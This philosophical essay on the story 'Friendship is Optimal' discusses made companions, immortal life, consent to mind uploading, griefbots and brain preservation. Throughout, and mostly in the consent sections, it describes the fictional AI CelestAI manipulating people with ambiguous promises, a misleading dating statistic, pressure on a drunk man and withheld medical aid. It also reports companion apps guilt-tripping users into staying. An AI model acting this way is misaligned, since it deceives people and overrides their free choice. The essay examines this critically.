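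A maker can therefore be justified in creating a companion to suit someone if the companion also has interests unrelated to that person and is free to change or leave. The maker can still choose a companion who is unlikely to want to leave, as the matchmaker does. If she stops loving him, the maker must not edit her to love him again, because the limits on value editing protect her as much as they protect Ada. This rule would sometimes make the shard's human unhappy, as David might be if Butterscotch moved to the coast to build boats.

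CelestAI's actual practice is hard to judge. Iceman has remarked that it values humans and the ponies it makes equally, but a maker can care equally about everyone who exists and still let one person's values decide who will exist. CelestAI designed Butterscotch to fit the character David already had. If she would prefer a bolder stallion, equal concern would require CelestAI to help her find one. No pony asks for this in the fan-written accounts of the story, perhaps because CelestAI doesn't make ponies who would.

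### What chatbots can tell us about company

People become attached to machines easily. In his essay for IEET, Danaher recounts that American soldiers in Iraq held a military funeral, with a 21-gun salute, for Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot that had saved their lives. Helton reports that 20% of high-school students have used AI romantically or know someone who has. Including students who only know someone makes the figure hard to interpret, because dozens of them may know the same person.

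Experiments suggest that this kind of company can make people feel better, at least briefly. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another study, the companion reduced loneliness repeatedly over a week. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect. But the person in the comparison was a stranger, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend.

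*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, describes a longer trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, impersonal or open). The voices seemed to have some advantage over text at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all the groups, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, depended on it more, and saw less of other people.

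The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so the last finding may only mean that lonely people talked to it for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one. It does show that a warmer voice isn't enough to remove the pattern among heavy users.

Butterscotch differs from these chatbots in almost every way that matters here. She remembers her whole life with David, has troubles of her own, and may be cross with him. If heavy users of chatbots are worse off because they have swapped people for something that can't care about them, their experience is weak evidence about life with her. Four weeks is also a very short time compared with a marriage, let alone an afterlife.

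The encouraging results don't transfer to Equestria either. The experiments measured how satisfied people felt, and the chatbots that satisfied them almost certainly don't care about anyone. So everyone in Equestria could report feeling loved even if every shard were full of puppets. To find out whether Butterscotch is David's friend, someone would have to examine how she works, and only CelestAI can do that.

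Another study by De Freitas and colleagues, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), is closer to CelestAI's own behaviour. When users of popular companion apps said goodbye, the app replied more than a third of the time with a message meant to keep them there, such as by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, tactics like these made people stay and send up to 14 times as many messages after their goodbye. The companies behind the apps gain when people stay, and so does CelestAI. A companion's maker can use affection to keep someone from leaving, and this may work best when the affection is real.

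### The friends you had before

David has at least one friend, James, before he uploads. James is with him from the start of the story and doubts that a pony game will be any good. James becomes a pony called Dark Roast and runs the coffee shop that connects to David's shard only now and then.

Danaher considers two ways in which robot companions might damage friendships between people. They might replace human company, for example in the care of the elderly, or they might get people used to shallow, undemanding relationships. He thinks both fears are overstated, and that a robot could even help. If a machine washes and dresses an old man, his daughter no longer has to, and they can talk as equals again. Equestria could do much the same for David and James, since neither of them will ever be ill or too tired to come out.

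But the daughter decides when to visit, whereas CelestAI decides when the coffee shop appears. Suppose an evening with James satisfies David's values by 6 points and an evening with a friend CelestAI made for him satisfies them by 9. If CelestAI only adds up points, it will leave the coffee shop disconnected on most nights. James won't object, because he will be having 9-point evenings with made friends of his own.

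People who love somebody don't usually think like this. Nozick wrote in 1989 that a couple who form a "we" don't want to trade up to a partner with better qualities. If David would swap James for anyone who was funnier, it sounds as if he never cared about James in particular. Ada's calculation needs correcting for the same reason, because it gave 0.2 to having close friends, as though any friends would do. Suppose half of that weight belongs to Ruth, whom Ada has known since school and hasn't seen since uploading. If the friends made for Ada are real friends, they fulfil the other half. With the theorem and the cello, but with her son still miserable, she scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. Seeing Ruth would raise that score, but replacing the made friends with better ones wouldn't.

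Friendships also lapse without a machine's interference. Aristotle thought it reasonable for childhood friends to drift apart when one has grown far beyond the other and they no longer enjoy the same things. But he said we should still treat an old friend with more consideration than a stranger, because of the past friendship. Light Sparks may well outgrow James after a few centuries of magic. That would be sad but ordinary, unless it happened because CelestAI kept them apart.

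Unlike any made friend, James also knew David when David was human and lonely, so he can tell him that he was never this patient before, or that he has told the story about his old flat wrongly. Butterscotch knows most of that history only from David. Nobody designed James to get on with David, either, so David has some reason to think that he earned James's friendship. A maker that took friendship seriously would let David and James decide when the coffee shop is open, even if Butterscotch would be better company on most evenings.

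## Can a person's values be satisfied for ever?

David and James can tell each other every story about the old flat in a year or two, but Equestria runs for hundreds of millions of years. David will also have plenty to read, since CelestAI keeps a copy of all human art, according to the tropes page *Friendship is Optimal*. Google estimated in 2010 that there were about 130 million different books. At one a day, David would finish them in roughly 356,000 years, with nearly all of his afterlife still to come. CelestAI could write him more, but by then he might not want to read them.

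### The Makropulos case

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that living for ever would be a misfortune. He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek in which Elina Makropulos's father tests an elixir of life on her. She is 342 and has stayed at the age of 42 for three centuries. Nothing interests her any more, so she refuses the next dose and dies.

Williams thought that people go on living because some of their desires give them a reason to be alive. He called these desires *categorical*. Ada's desire to prove her theorem is one of them. Wanting a warm coat for next winter is not, because you want it only on the assumption that you will be alive to need it. Williams argued that an endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it is clearly you, and if it suits the categorical desires you have now.

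If David's character stays the same, only a limited range of things can matter to him, and he will eventually have done them all. If his character changes enough for new things to keep mattering, his later life may have no connection with what made him want to go on. After a million years, Light Sparks might care only about a kind of music that David would have heard as noise.

CelestAI could edit out David's boredom if he agreed. Williams wouldn't have accepted this as a solution, because he thought of boredom as something like perception. A bored person is often right that their surroundings have little left to offer them, and removing their capacity for boredom would only stop them from noticing this.

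### Pleasures that come back

The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994) that Williams had overlooked an important difference between pleasures. Some are *self-exhausting*. If you climb a mountain to prove that you can, you have no reason to climb it again. Others, such as good meals, music and sex, are *repeatable*, and people still want them after enjoying them before. According to the website Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer thought that repeatable pleasures could last for ever if people spread them out properly. The same dinner every night would soon be unbearable, but CelestAI could presumably vary the meals.

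Williams required that an endless life contain something that would make boredom unthinkable. Burley (2009) recounts Fischer's objection that we don't ask this of an ordinary life, which can be worth living even though parts of it are dull. Jeremy Wisnewski agreed that Williams was too gloomy but thought Fischer needed to separate two kinds of boredom. Being bored for a century is less serious than correctly concluding that nothing worth doing remains.

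Repeatable pleasures may keep a life pleasant without giving a person much reason to continue it. Ada wouldn't stay just for the soup, though Lars might well do so for the parties. Matthew Sternberg, who hosts a philosophy podcast, holds a similar view. He agrees with Fischer that things valuable in themselves can't lose their value through repetition, but expects an immortal life to lack many of the goods that mortals enjoy.

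Ada needs a categorical desire that never runs out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) suggests three candidates: the pursuit of knowledge, love and friendship, and self-improvement. A scientist who wants to know how the universe works may never finish, though the basic laws of physics might turn out to be few. Mathematics is safer because there are always more theorems to prove. But a mathematician also has to stay interested, and could reasonably decide after ten thousand years that the next theorem wasn't worth proving.

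In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) distinguish *self-focused* desires, such as wanting to eat a warm cookie, from *other-focused* ones, such as wanting your child to enjoy it. The distinction helps explain why someone tired of every pleasure might still want to live. But in Equestria, CelestAI already provides for everybody else. Ada could spend centuries helping her son while he was outside Equestria, but once he had his own shard he wouldn't need her help, though he might still want her company.

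The oldest person on record died at 122, so neither Williams nor his critics have direct evidence about what happens to people after a thousand years. In *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), Burley proposes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's argument, in which a few people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to expect to be one of them. That seems about right for a human who takes an elixir of life. People in CelestAI's simulation can have a better chance, because it knows their minds in detail and can change them.

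The other half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Suppose that every century David loses a tenth of his concerns and gains new ones in their place. After a thousand years he still has about 35% of his original concerns, and after five thousand he has about 0.5%. So he has little reason today to look forward to his five-thousandth year. But in any century he shares nine-tenths of his concerns with the David of the next, so he always has some reason to want the next century. An eternal afterlife therefore offers today's David less than he might think, though he may never have a good reason to end it.

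### Counting states

Even if David never tired of anything, the computer's memory would limit how much could happen to him. Memory consists of bits, each either 0 or 1, so *n* bits have 2ⁿ possible arrangements, or *states*. Suppose the computer running David and his shard is closed, meaning that nothing enters from outside, and deterministic, meaning that each state fixes the next. After 2ⁿ steps, the computer has gone through 2ⁿ + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so at least one must have occurred twice. Whatever followed that state the first time must follow it again, so the computer repeats the same sequence of states for ever.

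A tiny computer shows how this works. Three bits can store the numbers from 0 to 7. Let the rule be to square the number, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 8. Starting from 0, the computer goes:

0 → 1 → 2 → 5 → 2 → 5 → …

The loop contains only two of the eight states, and the computer never returns to 0 or 1. A closed Equestria could likewise settle into a loop far shorter than the maximum, and the day David arrived might not be in it.

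If David and his shard needed 10¹⁵ bits (an invented figure), the maximum, 2ⁿ, would have about 300 trillion digits, compared with 18 for the age of the universe in seconds. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a loop within hundreds of millions of years. It matters only if a maker promises "for ever" and means it literally.

CelestAI could prevent the loop by adding memory or by letting in new information from outside. But new information can't give David endlessly new experiences if his mind stays the same size. He could go through his states without ever settling into a repeating pattern, just as the digits of π never settle into one even though there are only ten different digits, but he would still have a limited number of states. The number of possible days would also be limited, so eventually he would live a day that was exactly like an earlier one from his point of view.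 He couldn't remember most of his other days.

| Kind of endless life | Does it repeat? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mind in a closed, fixed world | Yes, in an exact loop | Nothing new ever happens after the first round |
| Fixed mind in a growing world | Some days must recur, but in no fixed order | The resident forgets nearly everything |
| Growing mind | It needn't | The resident changes a great deal and needs more and more hardware |

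### How long is "for ever"?

CelestAI can't add hardware for ever, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up and most galaxies are already too far away for its probes to reach. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson calculated that living things could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite amount of energy if they thought more and more slowly as the universe cooled, and hibernated in between. In 2000, two years after astronomers discovered the acceleration, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued that it makes Dyson's scheme impossible, partly because space would never cool below a certain temperature. So an honest maker should probably advertise a very long life instead of an eternal one.

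With finite resources, people who grow also use up their share sooner. Suppose CelestAI sets aside a million units of energy for David, and his mind uses one unit a year at its present size. He can live for a million years. If his mind grows steadily instead, so that its annual cost rises by one unit every thousand years, living for *T* years costs

*T* + *T*²/2000

and the million units last about 44,000 years. David might prefer the shorter life if the larger mind can do things he cares about that the smaller one never could.

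### A loop that nobody notices

Chatoyance, another fan-fiction writer, took up this kind of choice in *Caelum Est Conterrens*. Síofra, a middle-aged woman who loves *Equestria Online*, has to consider what emigrating permanently would mean, though she may not be able to understand it fully. Uploads in the sequel choose between kinds of immortality, some based on repetition and others on growth. The choice resembles Williams's dilemma. A person who stays much the same will eventually repeat old experiences, while one who keeps growing may have very little in common with the person who arrived.

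Suppose David chooses to repeat, and every thousand years his shard returns to exactly its state on the morning he arrived. He can't notice, because noticing would make the second morning different from the first. The hundredth round is as good as the first, judged by how satisfied he feels and what he believes. If the first thousand years were good for him, it's hard to see how an identical thousand could be bad.

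But by the same reasoning, a loop that lasted for one perfect afternoon would be good too, and hardly anyone would choose that. Fulfilment explains the difference better. If David values music and good company, each round gives him more of both. If he wants to master magic once, he does so in the first round and the rest add nothing. If he wants to go on learning for as long as he lives, the loop prevents it, because he never gets beyond what he knew at the end of the first thousand years. A longer loop leaves room for more of what he wants to do, but no loop is long enough to satisfy a wish to keep learning.

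He would also be wrong about his age. If CelestAI told him the truth in his tenth year, it would do so in the tenth year of every round, and he would be upset every time. A maker that only needed him to believe his values were satisfied would therefore not tell him.

### Novelty and purpose

A maker could avoid exact repetition using very little memory, by storing a counter in David's mind that went up by one each New Year and leaving everything else in the loop the same. After a billion years the counter would take up only 30 bits. No state would have occurred twice, but David would hardly be better off, so the kind of novelty matters.

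Yudkowsky's *Fun Theory* (2009), a series of essays about what would be worth doing in a world without today's hardships, emphasises *complex novelty*. A problem has complex novelty if solving it teaches you something you couldn't have learned from earlier ones, which the thousandth sudoku usually doesn't. Yudkowsky discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has edited himself to be fascinated by carving table legs, and has carved many thousands. The man is never bored, but few people would want to become him. Yudkowsky also defends boredom as part of what people value. A mind without it might find the best moment available and repeat it for ever.

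He thinks that challenges have to grow as people get better at meeting them. A brain of fixed size will eventually run short of things it can learn, so he expects people who live long enough to need larger minds, ideally ones that grow slowly. That avoids the problem of the table legs, but these minds would need more hardware, as David's did.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates feeling interested from having a life that is actually interesting. Technology could supply the feeling indefinitely, but an interesting life is harder to supply because the largest discoveries come early. A baby learns that objects still exist when nobody is looking at them and that other people have minds, and no later year brings a discovery as important. Most people of forty have already been through the steepest decline in such discoveries and don't seem to mind, so the future of Equestria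 sounds less alarming.

Bostrom worries more about purpose. When machines can do all the necessary work, people can still take up hobbies, but perfect technology would undermine many of the reasons to do those too. You needn't exercise if a pill keeps you just as fit. *Varieties of Doom*, an online essay, describes a resident of Equestria as "a wisp in the mind of God", which implies that the resident has little to do. Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live comfortably under machines that make all the important decisions.

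Some of Bostrom's replies resemble what Suits said about games. People can do things for their own sake, or set themselves goals to have something to aim at. They can also get purposes from each other. Suppose Butterscotch wants David to write her a poem for her birthday. CelestAI could write a better one, but Butterscotch wants David's. Nobody else can do this for him, and that will still be true next year. Such purposes last as long as people care about each other as particular individuals, which gives a maker another reason not to replace James with someone funnier.

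### Forgetting on purpose

A maker can also make old experiences new again by helping people forget them. 1000-Word Philosophy describes "recycling" categorical desires, in which a person forgets having satisfied them and sets out to satisfy them again. On a small scale this is harmless. People reread detective stories once they have forgotten who did it, and David might reasonably ask CelestAI to help him forget sooner.

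Ada's theorem is different because she wanted to prove something that nobody had proved. If the maker erases her proof and every record of it, she can have the excitement of finding it again and feel as satisfied as ever, but the theorem will already have been proved. Unless somebody tells her about the erasure, she will also believe something false about her own work for years, much as she did about her son. She could avoid the deception by agreeing that the maker may erase some of her proofs without saying which. She might enjoy this as a game, but it would be a poor substitute for new mathematics.

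Larger erasures can come close to killing the person who asks for them. Suppose that after five hundred years Ada is bored and the maker resets her to the day she arrived. The woman who wakes up has Ada's old enthusiasm for the cello, but she doesn't know the friends Ada has made since, or what Ada learned from them. If survival depends on continuity of mind, almost nothing connects her with the Ada who was bored. The reset gives the newly arrived Ada a second future, but it does little more for the bored Ada than death would. Her friends would lose her too, unless the maker also reset them, which would require their consent.

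Dyson thought immortality with a finite memory was hardly worth having if people eventually had to erase every trace of their origins to make room for new experience. His objection is strongest when the memories are erased permanently. A maker could move old memories into an archive that the resident could consult, as people do with diaries and photographs. The archive would have to grow, but storing a memory takes far less energy than running a larger mind. Ada could forget most of her third century and still look up how she met somebody. This is also safer than permanent erasure because she could restore the memories if she changed her mind.

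### Should residents be able to die?

The New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (2019) asks whether you would drink an elixir that had permanent effects and made suicide impossible. This is much less attractive than Elina Makropulos's elixir, which she could stop taking. If residents of a simulated afterlife can leave, Williams's argument becomes advice about when to do so. Gorman's warning against betting on being one of the lucky few is also much weaker, since an unlucky person could leave instead of enduring endless boredom.

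CelestAI has to be convinced before it grants a request to die, and there is good reason for some such check. A resident who asks to die on a terrible evening may be glad a month later that CelestAI refused, and granting the request by mistake would deprive them of hundreds of millions of years of life.

But CelestAI is a poor judge of such requests. Its goal is to satisfy values, and a dead person has no values to satisfy. It can also offer to edit out residents' boredom whenever they complain, and it is good at persuading them to accept. The fact that very few people tire of Equestria is therefore weak evidence that hardly anyone would want to leave. A fairer rule would let residents decide for themselves after a waiting period, perhaps ten years, during which the maker could tell them about alternatives but couldn't arrange their lives to change their minds. Made friends should have the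 same right, even if using it would leave someone else's shard emptier.

An upload who was tired of everything could pause their life instead of ending it. The game in *Caelum Est Conterrens* has a pause button that takes the player's character out of play while the world carries on. CelestAI could similarly stop a resident's program and restart it a thousand years later, so they could find out whether new music or new people had made life worth resuming. If they still wanted to die, CelestAI would have to delete every saved copy of them as well as stop the running one. Otherwise it could restart them whenever it thought their values had become easier to satisfy, and they would have no way to check beforehand that it wouldn't.

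## Is it right to promise such an afterlife, and can anyone consent to it?

A resident who can't check whether CelestAI has deleted every saved copy of them has to take its word. People who upload have to take its word for nearly everything, because they give up their bodies before they can fully test what it offers. In *Friendship is Optimal*, CelestAI promises to satisfy your values through friendship and ponies, and adds that it will all be completely consensual.

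A promise of such an afterlife can be false. It can be ambiguous, so that the hearer expects their values to be fulfilled but only feels as if they are. It can say the afterlife will last forever, which nobody can guarantee. Even a true, clear and modest promise can be used to manipulate the person who hears it.

### Testing the offer

CelestAI seldom lies, it intends to satisfy people's values, and most of what it tells customers about Equestria is accurate. But customers may be wrong to expect to wake up there, since an upload may only be a replacement for the person who died. The phrase "completely consensual" is also false in the ordinary sense, because CelestAI relies on its program's narrow definition of coercion, which customers don't have in mind when they hear the promise.

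The eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley held that you must keep an ambiguous promise in the sense in which you knew the other person took it. His example was the conqueror Timur, who promised a besieged garrison that no blood would be shed if they surrendered, then buried them alive when they did. He kept his word in the sense he intended, but he knew they had understood something else.

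By Paley's rule, CelestAI owes Ada what she expected. If it tells her that it will satisfy her values, and what she values most is that her son does well, she will expect it to look after him. A human salesman might not have known about the son, but CelestAI studies people closely enough to know what they expect, so if it plans to show her a copy of him, it is making the promise in bad faith. It could easily tell her that she will feel reassured about her son but that nobody will help him, though fewer parents would then sign.

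As for "for ever", physics probably rules out an endless life, and even a very long one requires extraordinary reliability. If the chance of a fatal disaster is *r* each year, the chance of lasting *n* years is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If *r* is one in a million, a resident has a 37% chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a hundred million. For a 90% chance of lasting a hundred million years, *r* has to be about one in a billion. CelestAI could reduce the risk by keeping copies around many different stars, but a fault in its own program might affect all of them, so it can honestly promise only to try. Nobody could make it pay compensation if it failed.

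Manipulation is the hardest fault to detect. Bukal, who commented on the story on LessWrong, liked that its characters leave conversations with CelestAI in whatever state of mind it wanted. Bukal suggested that the story go further and have CelestAI contradict itself when persuading different people. Such contradictions could reveal manipulation. Suppose CelestAI would tell David that girls want bad boys, and tell a bad boy that they want somebody kind, because those claims are the most likely to make each of them upload. Then neither has learned anything about girls, even if one of the claims happens to be true.

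### What makes consent valid

The *Nuremberg Code*, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, contains most of what people now expect of valid consent. Volunteers must have *information* about what will happen and the *capacity* to understand it and use it to decide. Their choice must be *voluntary*, made without force, fraud or pressure. They must also be *free to end the experiment*.

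Valid consent doesn't always require a way out, since people can consent to amputations. But if you can't go back, you can't undo a bad choice, so the other conditions for consent should be stricter. The only way out of Equestria is death, and CelestAI has to approve it. Yet CelestAI will upload anyone who says the right words, however little they understand and whatever state they are in.

Lars knew more about uploading than almost any other customer, because he helped to sell it and had argued with CelestAI about its methods. But he lacked the capacity to consent, since he agreed after drinking, and CelestAI may have put the alcohol in his blood. CelestAI had also pressed him hard. It once forced him to come to a center to talk to it, and enraged him there by calling him Hoppy Times before he had agreed to become a pony by that name.

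In many countries, someone who signs a contract while too drunk to understand it can cancel or confirm it once sober. Lars couldn't cancel, because by the time he was sober he had no body to return to. He eventually enjoys his new life as Hoppy Times, but that doesn't count as confirmation, since confirming a contract means something only if you could have cancelled it.

David was sober, and he knew the game well. Appealing to his loneliness wasn't wrong in itself, since dating agencies and choirs do the same. But CelestAI also tried to make the alternative look worse by telling him that at college the top 70% of attractive women chase the top 30% of men. The figures sound like research, but even if they were right, they would leave out the other women at college and every woman who wasn't there. A friend would have pointed this out, but a lonely young man is unlikely to notice it.

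David might well have uploaded if CelestAI had been honest with him. That lessens the wrong done to him, but it doesn't amount to consent. Similarly, your neighbour should ask you before selling your bicycle, even at a price you would have accepted.

Rachel's case is different again because she is a child. Anyone who got her away from her mother should have left the question of uploading until she was older.

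### When everyone else is leaving

Later customers may be sober, well-informed adults who upload because there is little left to stay for. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a process like this can spread through a whole group. In a town of 100 people, one person might upload whatever happens, another once one person has gone, another once two have gone, and so on up to the last, who will go once 99 have. The first departure would then lead everyone else to leave, although 99 of the 100 would have stayed if nobody else had left. If the person who was waiting for one departure had instead waited for two, only one person would have gone. The number of people who upload is therefore weak evidence of how many of them wanted an Equestria with no Earth to go back to.

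People who leave a dying village because its school has closed can still validly consent to the move. But CelestAI wanted people to leave the real world and helped drive them out, like a landlord who turns off the heating to get rid of tenants. It could probably have kept the hospitals and sewers running with machines. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal* notes that CelestAI's growing influence over the real world would let it arrange events so that almost anyone agreed.

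### Can anyone know what they are agreeing to?

Even an honest maker might face a problem that the philosopher L. A. Paul raised in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her best-known example is a one-time chance to become a vampire. In her talk *The Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014), modern vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, and your friends and family, who have all become vampires already, tell you that it's amazing. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019), Dracula demands an answer at midnight, after you have toured Romanian castles and listened to his charming minions, who think the choice is easy. CelestAI's later customers are in a similar situation.

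Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines such an experience as one that changes a person in two ways. It teaches them what something is like, which they couldn't have learned without it, and it changes their core preferences or goals. Paul's main real example is having a first child. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. The standard way to choose rationally is to give each possible outcome a value and a probability, and pick the option with the best expected value.
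2. These values and probabilities have to rest on sufficient evidence, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* explains.
3. In choices like this, the value that matters most is what the outcome will be like for you.
4. You can't know what it will be like until you have had the experience.
5. So you can't choose rationally by imagining the outcomes and comparing them.

The change in preferences makes consent harder. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) observes that many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they had. Nobody could have had that preference beforehand. The vampires' enthusiasm is similarly hard to use as evidence, because becoming vampires changed what they like.

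Paul doesn't conclude that people should never make such choices. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes her as saying that the decision to have a child can be rational, but not when you make it by imagining what having your child would be like. According to *Who are you?*, she thinks the central problem is that you can't make the choice both rationally and authentically, since an authentic choice would need knowledge that only the experience provides. She suggests asking whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. That might suit David, who likes finding things out, but it is less useful to a dying man who just wants to see his wife again.

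One reply is that people know more than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman argued that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul answered that such a person may already have had the transforming experience. Amy Kind thinks babysitting differs from parenthood in degree, so someone with a good imagination can use the one to imagine the other. Nomy Arpaly says we miss details because our imaginations are poor; few people, for example, have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, it would be cold by the time it reached the stomach.

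These replies work better for Equestria than for most transformative experiences. Lars drank a virtual beer before he uploaded, so the centers can evidently give living people some experience of it. Someone who spent a month of evenings there would know a good deal about the food, the company and the scenery, but not what it was like to find ponies attractive or to have no other home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that appeals to similar experiences and imagination are weakest for extreme changes, such as gaining or losing a sense. Getting a new body with a magic horn seems at least as extreme.

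Sarah Moss points out that knowing how often an experience goes well for people in general doesn't tell you your own chances unless you can rule out belonging to an exceptional group. Suppose 95% of uploads enjoyed their first month, but only 10% of those who had despised ponies did. Lars would badly overestimate his chances if he went by the overall figure. CelestAI probably knew which group he was in but had no reason to tell him.

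A better reply about consent is that it doesn't require knowing what an experience will feel like. A woman deaf from birth can validly consent to an implant that lets her hear, though she can't imagine hearing. Her doctors have to tell her what they will do, what usually happens to people like her, what could go wrong and what her alternatives are. Paul's argument shows that a maker can't tell customers everything they would like to know, but the maker must still tell them what it can. The lack of a way out is also more serious because people can't judge beforehand how much they will want one.

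### If the alternative is death

For the terminally ill, refusing is also irreversible. Suppose a man has three months to live and a chance *p* of surviving the scan. If he only compares three months with *p* times hundreds of millions of years, he should accept at almost any odds. But by the same arithmetic, a healthy person should give up fifty years of life for one chance in a million, so the reasoning is probably flawed.

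It ignores the gradual change in what people care about. If David loses a tenth of his present concerns each century, as before, we can count each century by the share of them that remains:

100 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1,000

So an endless afterlife is worth about 1,000 years to him now, if a year in Equestria is as good as a year on Earth. On the same assumptions, the dying man should upload if 1,000*p* years is more than a quarter of a year, that is, if *p* is above one in 4,000. Even someone who doubts that uploads survive might put the chance higher than that.

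David could have waited. Suppose he lives on Earth for fifty more years and then uploads, with a 5% chance that an accident kills him before anyone can scan him. By his present concerns, the fifty years are worth 50 and the rest of the future is worth 950, so the two plans compare as follows:

- uploading now: 1,000*p*
- waiting: 50 + 0.95 × 950*p* = 50 + 902.5*p*

Waiting is better unless *p* is above about 51%. If Equestria is twice as good as his life on Earth, the threshold falls to about 26%. These figures are invented, but they show why the same offer can be reasonable for the dying man and reckless for David. An honest maker would have told David he could wait, but CelestAI had a reason not to, because fifty years of ordinary life would satisfy his values less well than CelestAI could.

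The dying man's consent will be imperfect because he is frightened, may be in pain, and doesn't have time to study the philosophy of personal identity. But doctors accept consent from frightened patients, and in an emergency they treat unconscious patients without consent, because waiting would kill them and they would most likely want to live. By the same reasoning, imperfect consent should be enough for him if the imperfections come from his illness and not from the maker. He still needs to hear that the upload might not be him, because if he believes he is certain to survive, he hasn't agreed to the risk.

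For consent to be voluntary, the maker of the afterlife must also not be the reason that a person's alternative is death. A machine that can copy a human brain in working order could probably cure many diseases, but CelestAI invested in uploading. It also lets one man die when it could have given him medical aid. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal* suggests that continuing to persuade him instead may have been the best strategy under game theory. That is plausible, because if CelestAI treated everyone who refused, sick people would have less reason to upload. But a lifeguard who threw ropes only to people who joined his church would have the same incentive, and the people he saved would not have joined voluntarily.

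It can be right to offer uploading to dying people if they are told about the doubts and would still get any available treatment if they refused. By default, healthy people should not be offered it yet.

### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Companies already sell something a little like an afterlife. They train chatbots on a dead person's messages and recordings for relatives to talk to. Justin Harrison, whose company You, Only Virtual makes such chatbots, has said he wants to eliminate grief. The Otago Daily Times piece *Cuddling up to the computer* asks how the dead can consent to this, and whether new conversations could keep the living stuck in their grief.

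Unlike an upload, the chatbot only imitates how somebody wrote or spoke. Nobody has copied anything from their brain, so it can't make the dead person feel satisfied, though it may fulfil a wish they had, such as leaving their grandchildren something to talk to.

In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who study the ethics of technology at Cambridge, invented three products to show what could go wrong with selling chatbots of the dead. In the first example, a woman makes a chatbot of her grandmother, who never agreed to it. After the free trial of the premium version ends, the chatbot starts recommending a food delivery service in the grandmother's voice. In the second, a dying mother leaves a chatbot of herself for her eight-year-old son, and it starts suggesting that he will soon see her in person. In the third, a man secretly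 pays for twenty years of a chatbot of himself. One of his children ignores it and receives a stream of messages. The other finds it exhausting but can't switch it off, because their father signed the contract.

These cases are imagined, so they don't show how often such harms occur, but they include the people who will talk to the simulation, whom discussions of uploading tend to leave out. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska argue that these people should consent, as should the person whose data the company uses. They also want companies to limit the services to adults, make clear that users are talking to a machine, and provide a dignified way to retire a chatbot. Ada's son hasn't agreed to hear from her every Sunday for the rest of his life. He may be glad to, but an honest maker would ask him as well as Ada, and would let him end the calls.

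### Preserving brains

Other companies aim at actual uploading, in the distant future. In the most relevant method, *aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*, technicians pump a chemical fixative through the brain's blood vessels to lock the cells and their connections in place. They then add a kind of antifreeze and store the brain at a very low temperature. Nobody could revive a brain after this treatment, so the hope is that somebody will one day scan it and run a copy. In 2018 the method won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for keeping the structure of a pig's brain intact.

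That year, MIT Technology Review reported that the American start-up Nectome hoped to use this method on terminally ill people while they were still alive, and that its founders described the procedure as "100 percent fatal". Customers could join a waiting list with a refundable deposit of $10,000. After the publicity, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its research connection with the company. Other organisations, including Sparks Brain Preservation in Oregon and Tomorrow Bio in Germany, preserve people after death.

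*What are memories made of?* (2025), by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists on the science behind these hopes. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between its cells. The median estimate was around 40% both for the chance that someone could in principle recover any long-term memories from a preserved brain's structure and for the chance that a working emulation could be made from one. Co-author Emil Kendziorra runs Tomorrow Bio, but the answers came from the neuroscientists. Their estimates are guesses about something nobody has tried, and recovering "any" memories could mean recovering a phone number but not the person's memories of their marriage.

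The median respondent expected an emulated human brain around 2125, so somebody preserved in 2026 would wait about 99 years. Suppose the company storing the brain has a 1% chance each year of going bankrupt or letting it thaw. The brain then has a 37% chance of lasting until 2125, and multiplying that by 40% leaves about 15%. A customer who thinks there is an even chance that the emulation would be them would halve that to about 7%. Storage has failed before, when bodies in a vault at Chatsworth, California, thawed in the 1970s after the money to keep them cold ran out.

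### How far brain emulation has got

In 1986, scientists published the wiring of a tiny worm's 302 nerve cells, the first animal nervous system to be mapped. Forty years later, there is still no complete emulation of that nervous system. A map of connections doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, how the cells change with experience, or what the chemicals drifting between them do.

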